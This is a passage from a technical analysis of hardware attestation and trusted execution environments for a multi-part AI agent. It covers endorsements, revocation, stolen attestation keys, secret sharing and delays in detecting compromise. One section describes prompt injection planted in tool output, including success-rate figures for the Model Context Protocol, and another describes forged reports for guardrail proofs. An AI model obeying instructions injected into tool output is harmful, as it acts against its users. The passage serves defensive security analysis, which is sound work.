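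Revocation is more final for a GPU than for an Intel server with several processors, because the owner cannot replace the GPU's built-in identity key. This makes it harder for a dishonest owner to return under a new identity, but an honest owner whose GPU key has leaked has to replace the GPU.

Customers who use Nvidia's own attestation service do not have to manage reference values and certificate checks themselves, and Nvidia can change its verdict for all of them at once. But they depend on the service being available whenever the agent needs a new verdict. If the invoice agent's key service cannot reach Nvidia, it has to withhold the planner's keys or accept a GPU whose current status it cannot check.

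## Endorsements that say who holds the machine

Revocation helps only after someone has discovered a theft. A relying party can act earlier by refusing machines that an attacker could have opened, but then it has to know who holds each machine, and attestation reports don't include that. For example, Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start with. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by Ritual's developer, anyone can start this firmware on a TDX machine at home and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre.

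An ownership endorsement supplies the missing information through an organisation's signed statement that it holds a particular machine. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks the endorsement and confirms that both refer to the same machine. Existing designs differ mainly in who signs, what identifies the machine and how someone can withdraw the statement.

### Platform Ownership Endorsements

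Intel's design is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) defines its format. A POE contains the owner's name, a validity period and the machine's Platform Instance Identity (PIID). The PIID also appears in the machine's PCK certificate, which a verifier needs anyway to check a report. If the two PIIDs match, the verifier passes the owner's name to the relying party.

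The owner can sign a POE, or another company can sign it on the owner's behalf, but Intel does not. Nothing in the format stops an attacker from signing a POE that names a well-known cloud provider as the owner of the attacker's own server. The relying party has to decide beforehand whose signatures it accepts, and for which owners.

A large provider also needs reliable records of its own machines. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a procedure in which the provider records its processors' permanent identifiers in an inventory before the servers go into use. When a server first starts, it generates its PIID, and Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the processors inside. The provider issues a POE only if it finds those processors in its inventory. If maintenance later changes the PIID, the provider can use the same records to issue a new POE.

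The draft has no method for revoking a single POE. The issuer can either let it expire or revoke the certificate behind its signature, which also invalidates every other POE that depends on that certificate. Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet or batch, so that a revocation invalidates fewer POEs. An owner who still has the machine can also run an SGX Factory Reset, which gives the machine a new PIID that the old POE does not match. Intel's tool makes a POE valid for five years by default, but the draft recommends short validity periods, with a renewal at each TCB recovery.

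### AMD's provider key

AMD has not announced an equivalent of POE, but the VLEK, the signing key it supplies to enrolled cloud providers, has a similar effect. A report signed with a provider's VLEK indicates that the machine belongs to that provider, so the verifier needs no separate document.

A bank or a small hosting company probably cannot use a VLEK, since Sakurai finds little in AMD's documentation to suggest that AMD offers it to organisations other than cloud providers. A provider's machines share the key, so neither AMD nor the provider can withdraw the endorsement from one stolen server without affecting the others.

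### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, lets any organisation endorse both Intel and AMD machines. The organisation issues a certificate containing an identifier of the processor, in X.509, the format websites also use. On Intel machines the identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) from the PCK certificate, and on AMD machines it is the chip's hardware identifier. Sakurai decided against using the attestation key because it changes with every TCB update, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

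The organisation publishes its own revocation list, so it can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for Intel or AMD. Sakurai also argues that such certificates would help against the 2026 diversion attacks on attested TLS, which redirect an encrypted connection to a different machine running the same software.

The extra check is fast. In Sakurai's tests it added 5.2 ms on TDX, or 36% of the ordinary verification time. On SGX it added 5.5 ms, which was only 4.5% because ordinary verification in that test included a network call to a Microsoft service. Checking the revocation list took at most another millisecond.

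### The Proof of Cloud registry

Some hosting companies can't or won't sign endorsements. The Proof of Cloud alliance, whose members include Secret Network and Phala, instead verifies machines itself and enters their identifiers in a shared registry. Its specification has three levels:

- *Level 1:* people witness that a particular provider controls the machine.
- *Level 2:* a cryptographic check links the machine to a security chip that the provider has certified.
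- *Level 3:* monitoring continues after registration.

zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, describes its first registration ceremony. Members meeting at a conference registered five machines hosted by OVH and Leaseweb, two European companies. They sent random challenges, checked the TDX reports as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. These steps show that genuine TDX machines answered, but not where the machines stood. The evidence for the location has to come from elsewhere, such as the audits and site visits that zkVerify also mentions.

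Relying parties consult the registry through a server program. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the program checks an attestation report, extracts the PPID or AMD chip identifier, and looks for it in a list of approved machines and a list of revoked ones. The server returns a signed token only if the machine is approved and not revoked. Both lists are part of the server's software image, so a revocation takes effect only when the operator installs a new image.

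Several members have to sign each entry, and Sakurai reports that additions need a majority vote. This protects the registry against one dishonest member but makes adding an entry slower than having a single organisation issue a certificate.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Despite the paper's title, DCEA is separate from the registry, although the registry's Level 2 would use it. DCEA relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts and signs the record with its own key. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so the TPM's signature indicates whose data centre the server is in.

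The difficulty is to show that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are in the same server. An attacker might otherwise run the virtual machine at home and forward its TPM requests to a server in the cloud. On a server that a customer rents as a whole, DCEA prevents this in four steps:

1. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the host's software. This software includes the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, a program that offers TPM functions to virtual machines. An Intel processor feature controls the process, so the host's software cannot falsify the record.
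2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded hashes match approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that links this key to itself.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the public key into its TDX report.
4. The verifier requests a TDX report and a TPM report with fresh nonces. It checks that the key in the TDX report signed the TPM report, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

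An attacker who wanted the cloud server to answer forwarded requests would have to change its host software, and then the signing key would stop working.

DCEA also provides evidence about the hypervisor, whereas a POE shows only who owns the machine. Many attacks on confidential virtual machines start with a modified hypervisor. With DCEA, the modification changes the recorded hashes, which locks the key. The protection is weaker where the provider runs the host, as in most clouds, because the provider then controls the virtual TPM and its certificate.

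These benefits make DCEA harder to deploy. The provider has to give customers access to a TPM, and someone has to maintain the list of approved host software. Rezabek and colleagues built it only for TDX, because SEV-SNP reports have no values for software loaded after launch. It is also slower than comparing identifiers. Sakurai cites about 300 ms for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 ms for one from a physical TPM. That delay hardly matters when a key service releases a password once, but it would matter if an agent checked before every tool call.

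The following table compares the designs:

| Design | Who signs | What identifies the machine | Who can withdraw the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE | the owner or a company acting for it | PIID | the issuer, by expiry or by revoking a certificate; the owner, by resetting the machine |
| VLEK | AMD | nothing; the key identifies only the provider | AMD, but not for one machine |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation | PPID or AMD chip identifier | the same organisation |
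| Proof of Cloud | several alliance members | PPID or AMD chip identifier | the alliance |
| DCEA | the provider, by certifying the TPM | the TPM's key | the provider |

### What customers can use

VLEK is the only one of these designs in routine use at a large cloud provider. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* states that reports are signed with a VLEK on servers that several customers share. On a Dedicated Host, where one customer rents the whole server, the chip's own VCEK signs instead, so the report doesn't show that the machine belongs to AWS. enclaive, which sells confidential computing software, lists Azure and Google Cloud as using the VCEK.

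Microsoft endorses its Azure machines by certifying the key of each virtual TPM. The hardware's launch measurement on these machines covers a Microsoft software layer below the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published source code for this layer, but customers can't confirm that the running copy was built from it.

Google had no signed ownership statement for TDX or SEV-SNP when Ritual's developer compared the providers, though it was reportedly working on one. Google certifies its virtual TPMs, and Phala's dstack toolkit combines their reports with TDX reports when it runs on Google Cloud. This combination resembles the weaker form of DCEA. The DCEA researchers have run the full form only as a prototype, on a whole rented server at Google.

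POE has tools, but there is little sign that providers use it. Benny_Intel announced the first version of Intel's generator in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* in spring 2026. That version could only extract identifiers. By July, according to Bronk and colleagues, the generator could also build and sign POEs, and a second tool could check them. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal would benefit most, because they offered no endorsement of their own in the developer's comparison. Intel plans to eventually place the POE inside the attestation report, so some hosts may wait for that version before building a system to issue POEs.

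TEE Anchor is a prototype with public code. Only the first of the registry's three levels was running when the developer made the comparison. zkVerify describes the registry as public, but the developer found no way to search it. A relying party could check whether a particular machine was approved but could not look up the evidence.

### Forged reports from a stolen key

Suppose an attacker steals the PCK from a server at home and uses it to forge a report for the invoice agent's planner. The verifier also needs Intel's certificate for that PCK, and the certificate contains the identifier of the attacker's server. Changing the identifier would invalidate Intel's signature, and using an endorsed server's certificate would fail because the attacker lacks the matching private key. If the key service requires an endorsement from the planner's cloud provider, it finds none for this identifier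 and rejects the report.

Sakurai makes this argument for TEE Anchor, and it applies equally to POE, since the PIID is in the same certificate. The argument is sound, because with endorsements an attacker needs a key from one of the endorsed machines rather than from any up-to-date Intel server. Endorsements also exclude a home server that produces false reports through DDRop or Mior, because its reports trace back to a machine that nobody has endorsed.

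On AMD machines, the verifier should compare the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the VCEK certificate, which AMD signs. Sakurai points to the copy in the report, but an attacker with a Milan chip's root seed can write any identifier there.

DCEA alone does not offer the same protection. Its security proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. In principle, an attacker with a stolen PCK could rent a server from the approved provider, obtain a genuine TPM report from it, and put the hash of the server's TPM key into a forged TDX report. To detect this, the verifier would also need to know which processor belongs with which TPM and compare that with the identifier in Intel's certificate.

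### An insider at the endorsing organisation

TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Such attackers are dangerous because an endorsement covers an identifier, and anyone who has the key can use that identifier. If a technician extracts an endorsed server's PCK, reports forged with it carry the endorsed identifier and pass every check, even when they come from a computer in another country.

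An insider can also move the machine itself. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), the workshop paper related to Flashbots' article, describes a dishonest operator who removes an endorsed server from the data centre without resetting it. The server keeps its PIID, so the POE stays valid until it expires or the provider updates its records. If the operator did this a month after the provider issued a POE with the default validity, the server could pass as part of the data centre for almost five more years. A provider using TEE Anchor could revoke the certificate the same day if it noticed the loss.

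A third kind of insider leaves the hardware alone and installs a modified hypervisor. The POE remains valid and correct about the owner. DCEA can detect the change the next time the server starts, because the recorded hashes will differ.

### A key stolen before the purchase

An organisation can truthfully endorse a machine whose previous owner copied its key years earlier. The machine is in the guarded data centre, as endorsed, but the previous owner can forge reports with the same identifier. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the machine before it arrives. Sakurai makes the buyer responsible for the supply chain and mentions Factory Reset as a precaution.

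If the buyer resets the server before issuing a POE for the new PIID, the forged reports fail because the copied key leads to the old PIID. If the buyer issues the POE without resetting the server, the POE also covers the thief's reports.

It is less clear that a reset helps with TEE Anchor, which uses the PPID. Rezabek and colleagues describe the PPID as resettable, but Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers to future work. If the PPID stays the same, the old certificate for the stolen key will still match the new endorsement, so the reset won't stop the thief. Nobody can replace a leaked root seed on a Milan server, so the only safe choice is not to endorse used Milan servers.

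### Compelled access

A government may order a provider to give it access to a customer's data and forbid the provider to tell anyone. The endorsement remains true because the provider still holds the machine. Ritual's developer cites US national security letters, which come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters are a better example of secrecy than of access, because they demand records and do not order a company to attach an interposer. Other legal orders might go further, and the DDRop researchers list a legal order among the ways their board could get into a server.

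The developer also suspects that governments could obtain processor keys from Intel or AMD. This is speculation, but Intel does keep a copy of the secret used to derive a single-processor machine's PCK.

Using endorsed machines in several countries does not solve the problem if each machine holds the complete secret, because a government then needs access to only one of them. The developer recommends dividing the data so that no single operator has all of it, although this slows computation and increases network traffic.

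The developer quotes a more favourable view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. Glaze argues that the technology should make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", and that a provider has strong commercial reasons not to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy its business. This argument relies on incentives, so it depends on the provider and on the country's laws.

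### A careless entry

The list's reliability depends on how carefully members check each server before approving it. Suppose an alliance member approves a server because its owner has been a reliable supplier for years, but never learns that the server is in the owner's garage. The chip is genuine, the identifier is on the list and the token has a valid signature, so no later check will reveal the mistake. Requiring several members to sign helps only if the others investigate for themselves.

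The members also have an interest in the outcome. Proof of Cloud describes itself as vendor-neutral, but Phala sells computing power on machines whose reputation depends on such approvals. This is a reason to publish what the witnesses saw at each site, though it is not evidence of dishonesty. The alliance has also planned tamper-evident radio tags, which could show that someone has moved or opened a server since the inspection.

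Proof of Cloud warns that its token records the measurements from a verified report but does not approve them. A careless relying party that accepts any token would admit a listed machine even if it was running unknown software.

### Admission rules after the 2025 attacks

Blockchain networks needed other evidence about new machines once a valid attestation report was no longer enough to admit them. Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint Proof of Cloud effort in their responses to TEE.fail.

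Secret Network closed admission entirely after WireTap, then later reopened it under a mixed rule. Nodes hosted on Azure can join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other nodes must be on a list of approved machines or be approved by a network vote.

Marlin Oyster, another network, admits operators without individual approval if they use AWS Nitro, where AWS signs the attestation. Unlike TDX and SEV-SNP, Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against an AWS employee with physical access. But the source of trust is obvious, since the only signature belongs to AWS.

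### Trusting the operator again

A reader of the developer's essay objected that it explains why TEEs cannot be trusted and then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. If the customer has to trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon anyway, the TEE seems to serve no purpose.

The developer replied that the attacks break a TEE when an attacker holds the machine, and that an endorsement from a large provider directly addresses this condition. The developer conceded that dependence on a few companies is a drawback and that governments can still pressure them. POE and Proof of Cloud could reduce this dependence by letting smaller hosts provide endorsements too.

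Flashbots answers that endorsements require no new trust, because cloud customers already had to trust the data centre's owner with physical access to the machines. An endorsement tells customers who that owner is, so they can judge the company and hold it responsible.

This answer is convincing for the invoice company, which chose its cloud operators and has contracts with them. It also keeps the TEE's protection against remote attackers, except where an attack such as Mior gets past it. It does not help a network that adopted TEEs so that strangers could contribute servers from anywhere, because it requires the network to trust data centres, which the network had not intended to do.

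The developer accepts that a machine can be admitted without an endorser only if its hardware resists physical attacks. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on such hardware, including a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. That project alone will take four years.

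## Which claims about a composite agent fall when one part breaks

The composite claim about the invoice agent covers all its parts, so one broken part makes it false. But few people need the whole claim. A supplier disputing a payment wants to know whether the approved software checked the bank details, and an auditor may ask only who could read the company's records. These narrower claims depend on different hardware, and some remain true after a break that makes the composite claim false.

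### Four claims and what they depend on

The composite claim contains four smaller ones:

- *Model:* the approved language model produced the answers that the planner received.
- *Planning:* the approved planner chose the steps and assigned them.
- *Tools:* the approved tool server searched the records and submitted the payments, and the approved sub-agent checked the bank details.
- *Data:* nobody outside the TEEs saw the company's data.

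*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which presents an agent platform called Omega, has a similar list of what a company has to verify before trusting an agent's output: which model the agent uses, which tools it invokes and which other agents take part.

A valid report for the planner does not establish the tool claim. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, because attestation identifies the agent's code and not the services it connects to. The tool server therefore needs its own report.

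A valid GPU report does not establish the model claim either. The report covers the GPU's firmware, but software loads the model file later. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), deployments have to add the model file to the attested measurements, and not all do. If the planner's virtual machine in the invoice agent checks the file's hash against an approved value before loading the file, the model claim depends on the planner's report for this check as well as for the GPU driver.

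The dependencies look like this:

- Planning → planner's TDX report → Intel's keys
- Model → GPU report → Nvidia's keys, and also → planner's TDX report → Intel's keys
- Tools, for records and payments → tool server's SEV-SNP report → AMD's keys
- Tools, for bank details → sub-agent's SGX report → Intel's keys
- Data → all four reports
- All four claims → the key service, because the parts recognise one another by its keys

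### Breaking one part at a time

Suppose an attacker takes full control of one part but cannot forge reports for the others:

| Broken part | Model | Planning | Tools | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | falls | stands | stands | prompts and answers |
| Planner | falls | falls | stands | everything the planner handles |
| Tool server | stands | stands | falls for records and payments | supplier records and payment credentials |
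| Sub-agent | stands | stands | falls for bank details | suppliers' bank details |
| Key service | falls | falls | falls | all passwords and keys, and whatever they open |

If the tool server is broken, the planning claim still holds as a statement about code, because the approved planner still runs, but the planner works with whatever records the server sends. Those records can contain instructions that the language model treats as its user's, an attack called prompt injection. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, cite a study of the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. Across 847 attack scenarios, the protocol's design raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23–41% compared with equivalent connections without it. One weakness of the protocol is that the model receives the output of all connected tools together, with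 no record of which tool wrote what.

A broken planner does more damage. The claim about the model also fails, because the planner's virtual machine contains the GPU driver and checks the model file. The tool server still runs approved software, but it will submit any payment the planner requests.

Whether the company can still believe the tool claim depends on who checked the tool server's report. The result still holds if the key service checked it, but if the planner checked it and told the company that it passed, the company is relying on a broken component. Forough and colleagues describe attestation across a chain of agents as an open problem. Most attestation systems have one verifier check one TEE, but a request to an agent may pass from the user to a planner, then to specialist agents and tools. Nobody has proposed a complete method for combining the reports along such a chain, including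 how long they stay fresh, how to revoke them and how much authority each agent may pass on.

As a partial solution, each part could pass on the original reports instead of its own verdict. The company could send a nonce through the planner to the tool server and check the signed report that comes back. A broken planner could withhold the report but not forge it. The report would still not prove that the planner had used this tool server for a particular payment, so the tool server would also have to sign its answers.

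### Why the key service and the verifier matter more

The key service may run in a TEE so that its administrators cannot read the keys. If that TEE leaks, an attacker obtains every password and key in it. The attacker can then pose as the planner to the tool server and as the tool server to the planner, without forging a report. The real planner and tool server may be intact and their reports accurate, but anyone who relies on the keys alone cannot tell them from impostors.

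The parts could reduce this dependence by checking each other's reports whenever they connect. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol called CrossGuard that lets TDX and SEV-SNP machines attest to each other directly. An attacker with keys from the key service would then also need a passing report to impersonate a part. The stored passwords would still be exposed.

CENSUS compares a central key service with a virtual machine that creates its own disk key and uses a virtual TPM to tie the key to the machine's measurements. The second arrangement has no central store for an attacker to break into, but nobody outside the machine can withdraw the key, even after discovering that the machine is compromised. This arrangement also doesn't suit the invoice agent's database password, because the database has to know the password too.

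A broken verifier is as dangerous as a broken key service, because it can approve machines that do not exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses a two-stage check for blockchains, because Azure's attestation is too complicated for them to verify directly. A program in a TEE outside Azure would check the Azure report, and the blockchain would check only that program's TEE. Anyone who broke this TEE could approve any number of fake Azure machines without attacking Azure.

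Running the verifier in a TEE can also create dependencies between parts that were previously independent. The tool server's report depends on AMD's keys, not Intel's. But if the verifier runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, an attack on Intel's attestation can also make the company accept a false AMD report.

A verifier can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it. CENSUS found a bug while testing Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS warns that customers who do not compare the service's verdict with the original report are trusting the service instead of the hardware. A company using the service should therefore keep the original reports so it can recheck them with another verifier. It could also run the verifier on its own computer without a TEE, since it does not need hardware to protect it from itself.

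### Four kinds of break

So far, the attacker could not forge reports for other parts. Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of break:

| Break | What the attacker can claim | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen machine key, as in TEE.fail | any software under SGX or TDX, with the firmware versions in the stolen key's certificate | every verifier that accepts the machine, from any computer, until the verifier learns of a revocation |
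| False measurement under a genuine key, as in BadRAM, DDRop and Mior | that a backdoored virtual machine is the approved one | virtual machines on the altered server, while the attacker controls it |
| Stolen root seed, as in BadFuse | any software and any firmware version on that chip | every verifier that accepts the chip, from any computer, for as long as it accepts the chip |
| Leaked data, as in Skyfall | nothing false about the software, but a leaked key lets the attacker pose as its owner | whatever the leaked data reveals or opens, even after a repair |

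The invoice agent's sub-agent has little authority, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) can sign both SGX and TDX reports. If the key service accepts any approved Intel machine in any role, someone who steals the PCK of the sub-agent's server can also undermine the planning and model claims.

The company can limit the damage by assigning each role to particular machines. The key service would release the planner's keys only if the identifier in the PCK certificate belonged to the planner's server. A key from the sub-agent's server would then yield only the sub-agent's secrets. An ordinary list of permitted machines would not be enough, because both servers would be on it.

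### Illustrative probabilities

Nobody knows how often attackers break TEEs in real use, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose each part has a 2% chance of being broken, independently of the others.

The composite claim needs five sound parts: the planner, the GPU, the tool server, the sub-agent and the key service. The probability that all five are sound is

0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4%

The smaller claims depend on fewer parts. The planning claim depends on the planner and the key service, and the probability that both are sound is 0.98², or about 96.0%. The model claim also depends on the GPU, which lowers the probability to 0.98³, or about 94.1%.

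Redundancy can make a claim more reliable. Suppose three sub-agents check each supplier's bank details, and a payment goes ahead only if at least two approve the account. An attacker now has to break two of them. The probability that at least two are broken is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

With a single sub-agent, it was 2%. But each of the three sub-agents now holds the bank details, and breaking any one of them exposes the data. The probability of a leak rises from 2% to

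1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

As with Secret Network's shared seed, extra machines help against wrong answers but add places from which the data can leak.

Voting works well for the bank check because the answer is yes or no. It is harder to use for the planner, because two uncompromised copies of a language model may propose different but equally reasonable plans. Some component also has to count the votes, and if the tool server does this alone, an attacker who breaks it can override the vote.

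The calculation for five parts is too optimistic if the key service accepts machines that the company does not use. Suppose the service accepts any of 50,000 servers, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that an attacker has any given server's key. The probability that an attacker has at least one usable key is then 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, even if all the agent's own machines are sound.

### Splitting a secret

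Secret sharing gives redundancy without putting the whole secret on every machine. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is a point on a line, and each machine receives a different point on the same line. It takes two machines' points to determine the line and recover the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and gives machine number x the share 7 + 3x. To recover the secret, machines 1 and 2 combine their shares, 10 and 2. The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 in this arithmetic, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. Machine 1's share alone shows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits some slope, so that share reveals nothing about the secret.

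An attacker could still steal one share this year and another next year. To prevent this, the machines regularly refresh the shares by adding a random line that passes through zero, here 5x:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares, 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| New shares, 7 + 8x | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The secret is still 7. But an attacker who combines machine 1's old share with machine 2's new one gets a slope of 1 − 10 = −9, which is 2 modulo 11, and a secret of 8. To recover the real secret, the attacker has to steal two shares between one refresh and the next.

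If each machine has a 2% chance of being broken, a secret split this way has a 0.12% chance of leaking, the same as the chance of a wrong majority vote. The machines can still recover the secret if one of them is offline.

Splitting a secret across machines no longer protects it if one machine reassembles it for use. The company could split the database password across three key servers, but the tool server would still need the whole password to log in. A signing key is easier to protect, because each machine can produce part of a signature with its own share. If the bank accepts digitally signed payment orders, the three sub-agents could each hold a share of the signing key. Any two could then approve a payment without a separate program to count the votes, and the whole key would never be on one machine.

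Secure multi-party computation, a more general technique, lets machines compute on split data. Forough and colleagues say it slows computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, as fully encrypted computation does, which makes it impractical for interactive use of large language models. The invoice agent's planner and GPU therefore have to see complete prompts, and breaking either one exposes those prompts.

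### Two systems that expect TEEs to break

Signal, the messaging service, designed a backup system on the assumption that attackers will sometimes break a TEE. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SVR3, which protects a user's secret key with a short PIN. SVR3 splits the secret between Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's. An attacker who breaks two of the three still gets only a limited number of PIN guesses to recover the key. When the paper appeared in July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

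Attacks published since then show the value of this design. A malicious Signal employee with a stolen Intel machine key and an AMD root seed might be able to direct users to two false enclaves. But only AWS can sign a Nitro report, so the employee could not forge the third enclave.

Recovery requires all three shares. If each system has a 2% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. But if each system also has a 2% chance of being unavailable, recovery fails 5.9% of the time. Signal accepts this risk because users' phones keep a copy of the secret and can create a new backup. Only people who lose their phones during such a failure risk losing their data. Recovery takes 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year.

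SVR3 also assumes that an attacker can restore old memory contents only in whole pages, unless some other mechanism prevents finer changes. DDRop weakens this assumption because it suppresses individual writes, which are much smaller than a page. If such an attack broke one of the three systems, the other two would still protect the secret.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to services that run for months or years. A committee of TEEs holds shares of the service's secrets and votes on admitting and removing members. When the membership changes, the TEEs also refresh their shares, so a removed member's share becomes useless. In the paper's model, an attacker who controls only the host can only block or delay messages, while one who has broken the TEE can read its share and sign false messages.

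A committee of 3t + 1 members can tolerate t broken ones, and t + 1 shares reveal a secret. The team's mixed committee of four had one SGX machine, two TDX machines and one with CSV, a TEE from the Chinese processor maker Hygon. It handled about 25,000 writes per second, which was slower than four TDX machines (36,000) but faster than four SGX machines (20,000).

### When parts fail together

Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different TEEs are uncorrelated, and that an attacker can't break more than t members at once. Their test committees don't meet the second condition. One tolerates one broken member but contains two TDX machines, so a single TDX flaw could expose two shares, which is enough to recover the secret. Another, with seven members, tolerates two broken members but contains three TDX machines. The team used these committees to measure speed, but an operator who copied them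 would get less protection than the team proved.

SGX and TDX are also less independent than they appear, because the same Intel enclave certifies the attestation keys of both. A rule that limits members per TEE type would count them separately, so an operator should instead allow at most t members that share any one possible cause of failure. Three causes would then cover at most 3t members, one fewer than the committee needs, so even the largest committee requires at least four independent causes.

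The effect of a shared cause depends on the claim. The following table, again illustrative, compares independent failures with a single cause that has a 2% chance of breaking all the machines together:

| Outcome | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five necessary parts are sound | 90.4% | 98% |
| A secret copied to three machines leaks | 5.9% | 2% |
| A majority vote of three fails | 0.12% | 2% |
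| A secret leaks when any two of three shares reveal it | 0.12% | 2% |
| A secret leaks when all three shares are necessary | 0.0008% | 2% |

When parts tend to fail together, a claim that needs every part is more likely to hold, because there are fewer separate failures, but votes and split secrets lose their advantage. Even if only a quarter of each machine's 2% risk comes from a flaw that breaks all three, the majority vote fails with probability 0.57%, nearly five times the figure for independent failures.

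Using different vendors helps most against flaws in one company's firmware or processor design. Xu and colleagues support their assumption with the different histories of attacks on SGX and SEV. But server processors from Intel and AMD both encrypt memory deterministically and without freshness, and TEE.fail used this weakness against both. Buying from both companies therefore gives little protection from an attacker who can open all the servers.

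Different clouds help more in that case, because the attacker needs access to several companies' buildings. SVR3 varies both the vendor and the cloud. But Blockdaemon, which sells a split-key digital wallet, runs all three of the wallet's policy nodes on SEV-SNP when a customer chooses Azure. These nodes have separate memory but share a processor vendor and a cloud operator.

The processor generation matters too. If two companies rent Milan servers from different providers, both servers still have the same flaw in their boot ROM. Mixing hardware also doesn't protect against a malicious document that all three sub-agents read, since the same prompt injection may work on each of them.

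Even machines from different vendors in different clouds may share a signature algorithm. Someone who found a mathematical weakness in it might be able to forge reports from all of these machines without access to any of them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether attestation is affected.

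### Research on attesting agents

Most recent work on attesting agents relies on the TEE to withstand a dishonest host. Xie and colleagues, who move the relay between an agent and its model provider into an enclave, explicitly assume that the hardware's attestation is sound and exclude physical attacks. Their relay therefore protects against a dishonest operator who controls the software, but not against one with a stolen attestation key.

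Omega is meant to keep an agent's work confidential and correct even on compromised cloud infrastructure. Forough and colleagues say it runs on SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential computing, measures each agent, model and tool before use, and includes the resulting identity in messages between agents. These identities help an agent recognise its partners, but a false SEV-SNP report would undermine every identity measured on that machine.

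*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that an agent ran a particular safety check. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* links records of an agent's actions to the machine's attestation reports. In both cases, someone who can forge an attestation report can attach it to a check that never ran or an action that never happened.

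*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests its checks only in a simulation. Before an agent runs, the software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. It uses no signed hardware reports, so there is no TEE to break. It also does not repeat the checks for agents that receive the request later, though a composite agent would need them.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* offers a way to support the model claim without a TEE. The computer that runs the model can produce a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that it performed a particular computation. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the hardware or running the model again. Each interaction takes about 120 seconds to prove, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for an invoice due in 30 days. If the invoice agent used such proofs, the model claim would still hold after an Intel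 key was stolen. The data claim would still fall, because the computer that produces the proof has to read the prompt.

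## How a long-running agent learns that a component is no longer trustworthy

An attestation report describes a machine when the hardware signs the report. Suppose the invoice agent runs from 1 to 31 March, and the key service checks every component on the first morning. If an attacker compromises the sub-agent's server on 4 March, the reports from 1 March are still accurate for that day, but the company can't tell from them that it should distrust the sub-agent's work for the rest of the month.

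### The parts of the delay

The company keeps trusting a broken part until five things have happened. First, somebody has to discover the compromise. The vendor then has to publish new collateral, such as a revocation list, and the verifier has to replace its old copy. Next, the part's current credential (a temporary key or signed token that it presents to the other parts) has to expire. Finally, the connections it opened with that credential have to close.

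In the example, the attacker uses an interposer to copy the server's PCK and then runs a false sub-agent on another computer:

| Period | Length | Ends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise to discovery: a technician finds the interposer | 10 days | 14 March |
| Discovery to new collateral: Intel revokes the PCK certificate | 12 days | 26 March |
| Cached collateral: the verifier downloads the revocation list weekly | up to 7 days | 2 April |
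| Credential lifetime | up to 1 hour | 2 April |
| Open sessions: connections may last a day | up to 1 day | 3 April |

The agent can trust the false sub-agent for up to 30 days and one hour, so it finishes its task before anyone excludes the sub-agent. The 12-day figure matches the time from TEE.fail's publication to Intel's update of its revocation lists. The other figures are illustrative.

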